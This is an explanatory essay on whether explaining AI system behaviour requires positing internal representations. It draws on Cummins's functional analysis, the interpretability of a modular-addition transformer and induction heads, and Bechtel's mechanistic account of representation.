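# Whether explaining an AI system's behaviour requires positing internal representations

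## What counts as an explanation and what counts as a representation

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is a state or structure that stands for something and that a system uses because it stands for that thing. The lines on a street map, for example, stand for streets, and drivers consult the map for that reason. Most cognitive scientists explain at least the higher forms of human and animal thought by supposing that brains contain states that stand for places, objects, words or plans. Anti-representationalism is the view that some or all intelligent behaviour is better explained without such states.

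Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are a new case for this debate. Their developers write the training procedure but not the rules by which the finished system answers, so how it works is an open question even for them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether the behaviour comes partly from processing over representations, as in brains, or entirely from memorisation and "stochastic table look-up", which means retrieving stored answers with an element of chance. Yetman argues that representations drive at least some of it. These two options are not exhaustive, though. As Yetman mentions, organisms also rely on reflexes and on continuous feedback between perception and action, and a system that does more than look up answers might still work in one of those ways.

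### What one may want explained

Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a good language model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A researcher can ask several different questions about this behaviour.

A researcher may want to know why the model produced "are" on one occasion. A complete answer is always available, since a computer can log every number the network computed between input and output. The log would contain billions of arithmetical steps, none of which would need to be about anything. She may instead want to explain the model's capacity to get subject-verb agreement right across thousands of sentences. The log of a single run is little help there, because it does not show which steps would recur with a different sentence. She may also ask why the model makes errors on some sentences and not others, or why it succeeds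 in conditions unlike those of its training. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) reports a case of such success, in which models that had only seen subjects next to their verbs still chose the correct verb form when many words separated the two.

Errors are also evidence of how a model succeeds. Millière and Buckner distinguish performance on a test from competence in the task. A model may pass because the test items were in its training text, or because some shallow regularity happens to give the right answers, and then fail on a trivial variation. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that many algorithms can solve the same task, so success doesn't show which one a model uses, but edge cases and patterns of breakdown help narrow it down.

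Representations are most tempting as an explanation when a system succeeds in new conditions. Yetman calls behaviour robust when small changes in the surroundings would not upset it, whether or not those changes ever occur, and borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. An explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would differ for each set of conditions, while one that gives the squirrel a goal and some internal record of where things are would cover them all. This argument concerns the quality of explanations, and does not by itself show that anything inside the squirrel stands for the feeder.

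### How a language model computes

An artificial neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs, x₁, …, xₙ, by adjustable numbers called weights, w₁, …, wₙ, adds up the results and applies a simple function f to the sum. The output, a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), is called an activation and serves as an input to the next layer. A layer's activations together form a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. People therefore look among the activations for a state that stands for something in the current sentence or on the current game board.

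Training sets the weights. An algorithm runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The starting vector for "it" is the same in every sentence. At each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted blend of information from other tokens to each token's vector, with larger weights for tokens that matter more in the context. In models that generate text, this information comes only from earlier tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" into the vector for "it". Several attention heads do this in parallel, and different heads can track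 different relations, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. The model uses the last layer's output to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). A program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Developers first train the model on this prediction task alone, often over trillions of words. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, adjusting its weights using sample conversations and responses that people have ranked. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model can do nothing but predict tokens because next-token prediction was its training objective. The inference fails because fine-tuning also shapes the model, and because a training objective does not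 fully describe what the trained system does. Rejecting the inference is not evidence for representations, so one still has to examine the trained network.

### Vehicle and content

Every representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing. The content is what the representation is about, and it allows the representation to be right or wrong. For the street map, the vehicle is inked paper and the content is the layout of the city. For a language model, the vehicle might be a direction in a layer's activation space, and the content might be that the subject of the sentence is plural. Williams and colleagues point out that AI researchers use "feature" for both. Sometimes a feature is a neuron or a direction inside the network, and sometimes it is a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. This usage conflates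 what a model represents with which of its states do the representing.

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, distinguish derived from non-derived content. Printed words and numerals have derived content, because their meaning comes from convention and social practice. A brain state that is part of the thought that the cat is on the mat has non-derived content, because its meaning comes from natural conditions that it meets. The difference matters when a researcher finds a pattern of activations in a network and labels it "plural subject". She could attach that label whatever the network did with the pattern, so she needs to know whether the network's workings give the pattern that content.

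Philosophers disagree about which natural conditions would do this. Adams and Aizawa summarise the main proposals. For Fred Dretske, a state means a property if its function in the system is to indicate that property. For Jerry Fodor, roughly, a symbol means X if a law connects Xs to the symbol and other things trigger the symbol only because that law holds. Ruth Millikan ties content to a history of selection. All three proposals are more complicated than the obvious idea that a state stands for whatever it carries information about. That idea fails, but showing why takes some arithmetic.

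### Why carrying information is not enough

Mutual information measures how much one learns about one variable from another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X), the entropy of X, is the uncertainty about X before observing Y, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose X is the subject's grammatical number, singular or plural with equal probability, and Y is a two-valued state inside the model that matches X 90% of the time in either case. Then H(X) is 1 bit and H(X|Y) is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about the subject's number. It would carry 1 bit if it always matched X and 0 bits if it were independent of X.

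If the state instead matches the subject only 10% of the time, the mutual information is still 0.53 bits, because an observer who knows that the state is usually wrong can reverse it. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish correct states from mistaken ones. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several disciplines understand representation, gives a human example of the problem. A person who has just put on prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the left for things on the right. The natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where things are, yet its states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

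Almost everything also carries information about something else. The formula is symmetrical, so if smoke carries information about fire, fire carries exactly as much about smoke. Baker and colleagues observe that if carrying information were enough for representation, green leaves would represent past sunlight. Yetman notes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. One state usually correlates with several things at once. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and their activity correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small element of texture. The correlation does not determine which of these is the content.

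Fodor called the hardest part of explaining misrepresentation the disjunction problem. Suppose flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do too. If the state stands for whatever triggers it, it stands for fly-or-bee, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to machine learning, where "representation" usually means any internal encoding of the data. They argue that finding similar patterns of activation in two models does not settle what either model's patterns stand for.

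The usual remedy appeals to use and function. On this view, the frog's state represents flies because it guides the frog's snapping and because evolution selected it for catching flies, so the state is in error when a bee triggers it. Millière and Buckner hold that training can play the same role in networks as evolution, since it also selects states for what they contribute to a task. According to Baker and colleagues, some researchers test only whether a state carries information, some test whether the information is relevant and in a format that other parts of the system could use, and some test whether the system does use it. Baker and colleagues do not rank these standards. For explaining behaviour, however, actual use seems the right requirement, because a state that made no difference to what a system did cannot explain why the system did it.

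Millière and Buckner describe how a researcher could test for use and error in the agreement example. She trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations carry that information. She then removes the information, disturbing the rest of the activations as little as possible, and checks whether the model makes more agreement errors. If it does, the model was relying on the information. She can also examine a sentence with a singular subject for which the model wrongly chose a plural verb. If the probe classifies the subject as plural, and shifting the activations to the singular side corrects the verb, she has some evidence that the model erred because an internal state misrepresented the subject. Probing and removal show only that a state carries information and affects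 the model's behaviour. To call the state correct or incorrect, she still needs a theory of its function.

Researchers disagree about whether the capacity for error should be a test of representation. Jacqueline Harding included it in the criteria she proposed for language models in 2023. Yetman leaves it out, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can support robust success in a narrow task, so accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. Similarly, a driver with an accurate map can still get lost by holding it the wrong way round. Yetman seems right about explaining success, but this doesn't solve the frog problem. If a state could never be wrong about flies, it is hard to see how representing them would differ from merely responding to them.

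### Three readings of "requires"

The claim that explaining some behaviour requires positing internal representations can mean at least three things.

1. The production reading: no system could produce the behaviour without internal representations.
2. The indispensability reading: no adequate explanation of the behaviour can leave representations out.
3. The advantage reading: explanations that include representations are better, for instance because they are shorter or more general, even if others are adequate.

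An old-fashioned thermostat shows how the answers can differ. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms, because one metal expands more than the other, and at 20 degrees the strip breaks a circuit and turns the heating off. Suppose the bend counts as a representation of the temperature because it carries information about temperature and controls the heating accordingly. On the production reading, the answer is then roughly yes. A timer could keep the room at 20 degrees in steady weather, but if the weather changes and people open windows, some part of the device has to respond to the temperature or to whatever is altering it. Someone with a stricter notion of representation would still answer no. On the indispensability reading, the answer is no, because the metals, circuit and boiler explain everything the thermostat does without any mention of what the bend represents.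 On the advantage reading, there is some case for positing content. If somebody hangs the thermostat above a radiator, the room stays cold, and "it registers 20 degrees while the room is at 15" explains this briefly and would apply equally well to a digital thermostat with no strip.

The production reading is about every system that might show the behaviour, while an explanation of a particular system has to describe how that system works. Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment, which Millière and Buckner discuss, illustrates the difference. Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a gigantic store of all possible exchanges. If such a machine is possible even in principle, conversation does not strictly require the kind of internal processing that people use. But we can infer little from this about actual language models, which memorise only a limited amount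 and produce text that was not in their training data.

Philosophers have split the question in similar ways before. Chemero (2000), in *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, separates an ontological thesis, that cognitive systems contain no representations, from an epistemological one, that the best explanations of them need not mention any. He argues against the ontological thesis but allows that the epistemological one might be true. John Symons (2001), in *Explanation, Representation and the Dynamical Hypothesis*, leans the other way. He argues that psychological explanation needs representational talk, but that patterns of intelligent behaviour do not show that a brain contains anything like the symbol structures of a computer program. Kirchhoff, in *Anti-representationalism*, objects to the sceptics on both counts. He argues that their demonstrations support no general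 conclusion against representations, and that representational explanation serves an aim necessary both for understanding cognition and for saying what it is.

Five accounts of explanation bear on these readings. Functional analysis, developed by Robert Cummins, explains a capacity as an organised set of simpler capacities. Mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, what each does and how they are organised. In William Bechtel's version, some parts count as representations because they stand in for other things. Dynamical explanation describes how a system's state changes over time. Tonneau recounts how Timothy van Gelder argued for it in 1995 using the Watt governor, a steam-engine regulator that in van Gelder's view works without representations. Supporters of extended cognition hold that cognitive processes sometimes include things outside the brain, such as the notebook of a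 man with Alzheimer's disease. Adams and Aizawa resist this conclusion, partly because they think cognition requires non-derived content. Behaviour-first explanation starts from what an AI system does across many conditions and the training that shaped it, and brings in internal states only if those leave something unexplained.

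## Functional analysis: Cummins on explaining capacities

The philosopher Robert Cummins tried to describe how scientists explain a system's ability by what its parts contribute to it. His original account does not mention representation, so it is a useful starting point for finding out where, if anywhere, such explanations need representational content.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, begins with dispositions. To call sugar soluble is to say that it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Most things wouldn't, so something about sugar must explain why it does. Cummins describes two strategies for explaining dispositions, subsumption and analysis.

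Subsumption treats the behaviour as an instance of a general law. For example, some objects rise when released under water because they weigh less than the water they displace. By Archimedes' principle, the water pushes such an object up with a force equal to the weight of the displaced water, so the net force on it points upwards. These laws apply to everything, including objects that sink.

Analysis breaks a disposition d into simpler dispositions d₁, …, dₙ, belonging to the system or to its parts, whose organised exercise amounts to an exercise of d. Cummins's example is an assembly line, which can make a product that no single worker needs to be able to make, because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks are done in a certain order. Cummins says that such an organisation follows a "program", by which he means only that one could draw it as a flow chart. If biologists analyse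 digestion or circulation far enough, they reach capacities simple enough to subsume under general laws.

From this he derives a definition of function. A part x of a system s has the function of φ-ing, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to ψ, if and only if:

1. x is able to φ in s, and
2. A adequately explains the system's capacity to ψ partly by appealing to x's ability to φ.

The heart can pump, and the standard account of how the circulatory system transports food and oxygen appeals to the heart's pumping. Pumping is therefore the heart's function relative to that account.

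Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel assumed that a part's function explains why the part is there. Cummins thinks this misunderstands evolution. Some single-celled organisms in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a structure that expels excess water. Some marine species have one too, although their problem is too little water. The vacuole almost certainly has the same origin in both, so its effects in fresh water can't explain why it is there. Mutations change an organism's genetic plan whether or not the change is useful, and selection then only weeds out bad plans.

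This argument doesn't seem to carry over to neural networks because, as Millière and Buckner point out, training does select states for what they contribute to a task. A historical notion of function like Millikan's therefore suits trained networks better than Cummins would say it suits hearts. Still, knowing why training produced a state does not tell us how the network uses it, which is the kind of question Cummins's 1975 account addresses.

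### When an analysis is worth having

A functional analysis can be true but pointless. For example, every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and these sounds combine into an overall noise that throbs because of the heartbeat. By the definition above, the heart seems to have the function of producing a throbbing sound.

Cummins replies that the interest of an analysis depends on three things: how much simpler the analysing capacities are than the capacity they explain, how different in kind they are, and how complex their organisation must be to produce it. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three. Explaining how a machine solves logic problems by its ability to store ones and zeros does very well, because nearly all of the explanation lies in how the simple abilities are organised. This is also why a person and a computer might solve a problem in substantially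 the same way despite being made of different materials, whereas a bell and a synthesiser can make similar sounds for unrelated reasons. He admits that this is all a matter of degree, with no sharp line between good analyses and silly ones.

This account defines functional analysis in terms of parts, abilities and organisation, so it doesn't require representational content. The heart doesn't represent blood, and a worker's place on an assembly line doesn't depend on what he thinks the product is for. Even a flow chart for a computer could consist entirely of instructions such as "if this switch is up, lower that one".

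### What an adding machine adds

Representational content enters a functional analysis through the choice of which capacity to explain. In a book on psychological explanation, Cummins (1983) discussed abilities such as calculating and speaking a language. He held that a system is cognitive if what it does makes sense as reasoning, with outputs that follow from its inputs as conclusions follow from premises. Only things that can be true or false can follow from one another in this sense, so one electrical pulse can cause another but can't follow from it.

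Adding is a simpler case of the same problem, and Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of *Meaning and Mental Representation*, works through it. Addition takes two numbers to a third. Numbers are not physical states, so no machine can literally take them in. An adding machine takes in a sequence of button presses and produces a pattern on a display. Let g be the function from presses to displays. The machine satisfies g, because the arguments and values of g are its own physical states. It adds only if there is an interpretation I, a mapping from presses and displays to numbers, such that

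g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y)

If someone presses 2, +, 3 and =, the machine displays "5". Here I(x) is the pair (2, 3) and I(y) is the number 5, so the condition holds. Cummins compares this to London's Tower Bridge. The lower span is the physical process that leads from the presses to the display, the upper span is the addition that takes the numbers to their sum, and the interpretation connects the two spans at each end. Egan uses a similar adding device in *How to think about mental content* to distinguish vehicle from content.

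An engineer can explain how the machine gets from presses to display by analysing g into steps, each of which is an ordinary causal process that can be described without mentioning numbers. But she needs the interpretation to explain why going through these steps amounts to adding.

Cummins thinks that an adding machine represents numbers because it adds, and that this dependence is more important than the reverse one. If the factory mislabelled the buttons and crossed the display wires, the figure "5" on the display would still mean five to us. But a user could work out what each button and display means in the machine by looking for a mapping under which the machine adds. Calling the display scrambled makes sense only if its states have a meaning in the machine apart from the conventional one. The printed numerals therefore have derived content, while the content of the machine's states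 depends on how the machine works.

Cummins calls this kind of representation s-representation, where "s" stands for simulation. It comes in degrees, as does the fit of a scientific model. A programmer may intend a data structure to stand for an opponent's hand in bridge and label its parts with the names of cards, but if the program fails completely, the structure does not represent the hand.

Dietrich (1989) generalizes the requirement, arguing that to explain cognitive capacities as capacities to compute functions, we must posit mental states and interpret them. If so, we need representations to explain a machine's behaviour as adding. This result is fairly modest because it follows from how we described the capacity. We can explain why certain segments of the display lit up without referring to numbers.

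### Too many interpretations

Some interpretation is very easy to find. We could even interpret the adding machine as multiplying. After "2 + 2" the display reads "4", which we interpret as 4, the product of 2 and 2. After "1 + 3" it reads "4" again, but now we have to interpret it as 3, the product of 1 and 3. This interpretation works only if we ignore the display and do the multiplication ourselves.

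Cummins calls this cheating and requires interpretation to be direct, meaning that the system has to do the computing and the interpretation should be relatively trivial. He admits that he cannot define directness. Requiring the two functions to have the same structure isn't enough, since x + y has the same structure as 2π(x + y), and a simple adding machine doesn't compute the latter. He assumes that an acceptable definition exists because the standard explanation of adding machines depends on one, and he takes that explanation to be correct. This may well be reasonable for adding machines, where everyone agrees on the right interpretation, but it helps less with language models, where people disagree about which interpretation is right.

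Cummins accepts that many interpretations remain even if we exclude the cheats. A machine that simulates addition also simulates other, less familiar functions, but this doesn't undermine the explanation of how it adds. He thinks his theory avoids the disjunction problem for the same reason. The frog's state simulates the presence of flies poorly and the presence of flies or bees better, and on his theory there is no further question about which of these it "really" represents.

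Cummins doubts that we can choose among interpretations by asking what the system uses the state for, as other philosophers propose. Suppose a process in a robot has the same structure as both some numerical function and events in the robot's surroundings. The robot will pick up rubbish equally well whichever interpretation we give, because its success depends only on the physical structure. So natural selection or training could not favour one content over the other.

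In his 1996 book, *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins distinguished a representation's content from its target. The target is what some part of the system is supposed to be representing on a given occasion, and the content is what the representation does represent. For example, a navigation device might have a component whose job is to hold a map of the city the car is in. If the car is in Montreal but the device has loaded a map of Toronto, the target is the layout of Montreal and the content is the layout of Toronto. The map may be perfect as a map of Toronto, and the error lies in applying it to Montreal. In the 1989 theory, by contrast, what a symbol represents depends on the processes that operate on it, so if a process is faulty enough, the symbol has no such content to misapply. The drawback of the new distinction is that it relies on functions again, because the component's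 function determines the target.

### A network that adds on a circle

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that does modular addition. The network received tokens for two numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and had to produce the remainder of a + b after division by 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised the answers for these pairs early in training, but began to answer correctly on the others only much later. A table of the training answers would not contain those other answers, so the network had to be using some procedure that the researchers could try to discover.

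The procedure turns addition into rotation. It's easier to follow with 7 in place of 113. The numbers 0 to 6 are spaced equally round a circle, so that each step is an angle of w = 2π/7, or about 51.4°. Then 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. This matches the arithmetic, since 3 + 5 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

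A network can encode a position on the circle as two activations, the cosine and sine of the angle. To add two angles it can use these identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For a = 3 and b = 5, the first line gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, and the second gives about 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°. The network then gives each possible answer c a score:

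cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos wc + sin(w(a+b)) sin wc

The right answer scores 1 and all others score lower. With 113 numbers, however, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1. Using several circles with steps of different sizes and adding up the scores solves this problem. The table shows the scores for 3 + 5 with modulus 7, first with steps of w, then with steps of 2w.

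| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of w | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Steps of 2w | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Nanda and colleagues found five such circles in the network they examined most closely. The network's attention and later units computed the products approximately. Removing the five corresponding frequencies ruined its performance, while removing the others did no harm. This is a very good analysis by Cummins's standards, because multiplying and adding activations is simpler than modular addition and different in kind, and a fairly elaborate organisation connects the two.

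We can describe the same steps without saying that any state represents a number. One token sets a pair of activations to −0.90 and 0.43, and another sets a second pair to −0.22 and −0.97. Later units combine these four values into two, which raise a third token's score above the rest. The decimals measure the activations, as "1.5 volts" measures a battery's voltage, and need not stand for anything. This description predicts every output and the effects of altering an activation. It can even include the circle, since the tokens correspond to positions on a ring and the network moves between them by rotation.

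Without an interpretation, we lose the fact that the network gets the answer right. The third token is no better a response than any other, and no token is an error. The tokens only form a regular pattern. We also lose the connection with a person who works out the same sum by counting round a clock face, because that person's nerves and fingers have little in common with the network's units.

The network also adds correctly if its tokens stand for different numbers. Suppose each token stands for twice its usual value, again wrapping round at 7. Token "3" then stands for 6, token "5" for 3 and token "1" for 2. Since 6 + 3 is 9, which wraps round to 2, the network's answer is still correct. The interpretation only assigns numbers to the tokens, and the network does the adding. Multiplying by any whole number from 1 to 6 also works, which gives six interpretations for modulus 7 and 112 for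 modulus 113. Nothing in the network's workings favours one of them. The training data don't either, because the same answers are correct under all of them. The workings determine that the tokens stand for things that add like numbers on a ring, but "3" stands for three by a convention of the people who wrote the data.

Other networks add in other ways. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some small networks trained on modular addition average the two positions on the circle, which makes the strength of the correct score depend on the difference between a and b. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do ordinary addition by combining many rules of thumb, with neurons that respond, for instance, when a number falls in a certain range. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix, and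 proposed that they add by a version of the rotation method. These researchers disagree about the program, but they all treat internal states as standing for numbers or their properties, as one would expect if the capacity to be explained is addition.

### Are functions relative to the explainer's interests?

On Cummins's definition, a part has a function only relative to an analysis, and people decide what to analyse. If representation depends on function, what a part represents might depend on the researcher's interests.

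The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* illustrates the worry with an example from Paul Griffiths. A bit of dirt lodged in a pipe happens to work as a one-way valve. It contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow, so it seems to have a function. According to the encyclopedia, Cummins replies that there is no objective distinction between genuine functions and other effects. Cummins concedes less in the 1975 paper, where he writes that he cannot take seriously the idea that such distinctions are arbitrary. His three conditions are meant to make some analyses better than others, regardless of anyone's interests. But the conditions are a matter of degree, so they reduce the problem without removing it.

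Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, accepts that Cummins's functions are relative to an explanation and argues that this is harmless. He starts from the common idea that a representation of X is a state with the function of tracking X. Most theories that share this idea define the function by history, but Hacohen uses Cummins's definition. A neural component represents X, relative to an explanation of some capacity, if the component can track X and the explanation succeeds partly by appealing to that ability.

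His example is the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when we turn our heads. Nerve fibres from the inner ear fire at a rate that correlates with the head's velocity, and other cells turn this signal into a command to the eyes. Relative to that explanation, the fibres represent head velocity. The account also allows for error, because the explanation assigns the function to a type of fibre. If one person's fibres fail to track head velocity, they malfunction and misrepresent it.

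Justin Garson objected to definitions of this kind on the grounds that a part doesn't malfunction merely because it fails to do what we want. His example is that he would like his hands to have retractable metal claws, but they aren't defective for lacking them. Hacohen answers that for the lack to count as a malfunction, at least some hands would have to be able to produce claws, and some successful explanation of a human capacity would have to appeal to this ability. Researchers can choose which capacity to study, but not what the fibres track or whether the reflex depends on it.

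A simpler account would leave out the explanation and say that a component represents X if the capacity depends on its tracking X. Hacohen objects that the reflex also depends on the fibres' tracking the movement of fluid in the ear's canals, so only the explanation singles out head velocity. This seems a little hasty, because a physiologist could explain the reflex by saying that the fibres track the fluid and that the fluid lags behind the head. The reason to prefer head velocity is that the eyes have to compensate for the head's movement to keep the gaze steady. What the fibres represent therefore depends largely on the capacity itself, which the animal has whether or not anyone wants to explain it. The researcher's interests still matter to some extent, because one component can serve several capacities. Certain cells in the visual cortex help animals detect both the orientation of edges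 and differences in contrast, and on Hacohen's view they represent one or the other depending on what the researcher is explaining.

Karen Neander raised a different problem, that it would be circular to explain mental content by functions that depend on researchers' explanatory aims, because those aims are themselves mental states with content. Hacohen replies that he only wants to capture the notion of representation that neuroscientists use, not to explain thought in general. The reply works for that purpose, and a similar account could serve people who study AI systems. If a good explanation of a model's grammatical agreement appeals to a state that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, they can call that state a representation. But they can't use this as evidence that the model has thoughts whose content doesn't depend on its interpreters. Adams and Aizawa, who hold that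 cognition requires non-derived content, would presumably not accept such a representation as sufficient for it.

### Functional analysis applied to language models

*Making sense of transformer success* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) argues that researchers already explain language models in Cummins's way. It discusses three abilities that psychologists had studied in people and other researchers then tested in models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation.

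One capacity is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In Michal Kosinski's tests, which ask about characters with false beliefs, GPT-3.5 did about as well as three-year-olds and GPT-4 about as well as seven-year-olds. Another is entity tracking. Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster described boxes and a series of changes to their contents, then asked what was in a given box. GPT-3.5 was right more than 90% of the time after one change, but its accuracy fell to somewhat over 25% after seven. The article also covers property induction, such as judging that if cats have a certain bone, lions are more likely to have it than giraffes. GPT-4 mostly judged such arguments as people do, but it failed on cases where adding a premise should make an argument weaker.

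*Making sense of transformer success* treats these abilities as sub-capacities that together help explain the models' command of language. It then breaks theory of mind down into success on various false-belief tasks, and success on one such task into correct answers to 16 prompts in eight scenarios. The article is neutral on whether the models have these abilities, and it acknowledges that the analysis may be wrong.

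Even if every test result stands, this looks like a weak functional analysis. Correct answers to 16 prompts are evidence of the capacity, or examples of it, and there is no program by which giving those answers produces an understanding of other people's beliefs. By the standards of the 1975 paper, the component capacities should be simpler than the capacity they explain and different in kind. A list of test items is closer to explaining a noise by smaller noises.

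The same article describes a better candidate, although it presents the case as a mechanistic explanation. Nelson Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 that small transformers with two layers of attention can continue repeated sequences. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and "Marie" appears again later, such a model predicts "Curie". In their analysis, one operation compares the current token with earlier tokens to find a match, and another copies the token that came after the match. Neither operation can continue a sequence by itself, and much of the explanation depends on their order. We can also specify this capacity in terms of tokens alone, so the analysis works whether or not "Marie" stands for anyone.

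Elhage and colleagues could also identify the attention heads that perform the two operations. *Making sense of transformer success* notes that Cummins required this step in 1983. In his view, breaking a capacity into sub-capacities does not explain it until someone shows which components have those sub-capacities. The article concedes that finding the components is hard for theory of mind and the other psychological abilities, because the networks are so opaque. It adopts the view that a functional analysis without the components is a sketch of a mechanism, with parts missing.

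## Mechanistic explanation: Bechtel on parts that stand in for things

A mechanistic explanation describes how organised parts produce a phenomenon, so it has to identify which parts of the system carry out each step. A flow chart of a capacity doesn't identify them. Scientists can present a mechanistic explanation in words, diagrams, equations or a simulation. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, stress that the mechanism itself explains nothing. Mechanisms usually operate long before anyone understands them, and scientists sometimes propose mechanisms that don't exist.

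### Taking a system apart

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two heuristics that biologists use to find mechanisms. Decomposition divides a system into component operations or parts. Localisation assigns an operation to a part. For example, biochemists divide the process by which cells extract energy from food into three stages. They locate one in the fluid of the cell, one inside the mitochondrion (a small structure within the cell) and one in the folds of the mitochondrion's inner membrane.

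Most ways of dividing a system into parts don't help explain what the system does. Bechtel and Abrahamsen borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who points out that any system could be diced into cubes, but the cubes would not do anything that helps explain its behaviour. Neural networks pose a similar problem because their obvious parts, such as neurons and attention heads, often have no clear role of their own, as Williams and colleagues note.

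Linking a part to an operation is evidence that both are real. In 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade argued that the Golgi apparatus, which biologists had seen in stained cells since the nineteenth century, was an artefact. They could produce similar shapes from materials much like the stains. But Palade later showed that newly made proteins move to that area of the cell, which concentrates them for secretion. Serious researchers then stopped doubting that the structure existed.

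Bechtel and Richardson call these strategies heuristics because they can fail. Researchers often begin by assuming that one part is responsible for the whole activity, which Bechtel and Richardson call direct localisation. But several parts may share the activity, and they may depend on each other so much that studying each one alone is misleading.

### Fermentation

Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner reported that juice pressed from yeast could do this without living cells. He attributed the activity to a single dissolved substance, which he called zymase. He also mentioned the difficulty that the enzymes then known only split compounds by adding water, while fermentation is a more complicated change.

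This was a direct localisation, and it was wrong about the number of parts. Over the following decades Gustav Embden, Otto Meyerhof and other biochemists replaced zymase with a series of reactions, most of which have their own enzyme. Researchers have since rebuilt the whole pathway from glucose to alcohol out of twelve purified enzymes.

Biochemists usually draw the pathway as a line from glucose to alcohol, with other substances entering and leaving at the side. Bechtel, in *Organization and Biological Mechanisms*, observes that following these side reactions often reveals cycles. A reaction in the middle of the pathway converts NAD⁺, a molecule that accepts electrons, to NADH. The last reaction, which makes the alcohol, converts NADH back to NAD⁺. The cell has only a small stock of NAD⁺, so if the last reaction stops, the middle one soon stops too, although it comes earlier in the line.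 ATP, which cells use to store energy, is part of another cycle, because the first reactions consume some of the ATP that later ones produce.

A biochemist who studied the middle enzyme in a test tube with plenty of NAD⁺ would learn what it does, but not why it stops working in a cell whose last enzyme is defective. In *Building interlevel pathways*, Bechtel (1986) concluded from the history of this research that identifying the functional units is an important part of an explanation but not the only part.

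Fermentation still has distinct enzymes with distinct jobs. *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (2013) argues that some explanations in systems neuroscience use neither decomposition nor localisation, so either the notion of mechanistic explanation must be broadened to include them or they are counterexamples to it. Neural networks could be similar, since ordinary training doesn't force a network to keep its operations in separate parts.

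### What makes a part a representation

A mechanism need not contain representations. The enzymes in yeast, for example, act on sugar but don't stand for it. Bechtel brings in representations when a system has to coordinate its behaviour with something and one of its states stands in for that thing. *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) distinguishes three components: what is represented, the representation, and the consumer that uses the representation.

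Bechtel begins with a definition of designation by the computer scientist Allen Newell. X designates Y relative to a process P if, when P takes X as input, P's behaviour depends on Y. A driver with a map of a city can plan a route without seeing the streets, because her choices depend on the map and, through the map, on the streets.

This leaves open what makes X stand for Y. Some philosophers have appealed to what produces X, others to what uses it. Bechtel thinks that the use determines what X stands for, and takes an example from Ruth Millikan. Suppose that engineers install an instrument to detect radiation leaks, and there never is a leak. Every alarm is false, so the alarms have never correlated with leaks. They still represent leaks, because that is their function for the people who respond to them. If a loose wire sets off the alarm, on Bechtel's account it is a false report of a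 leak, whereas it would be a correct report about the wire if correlation fixed its content.

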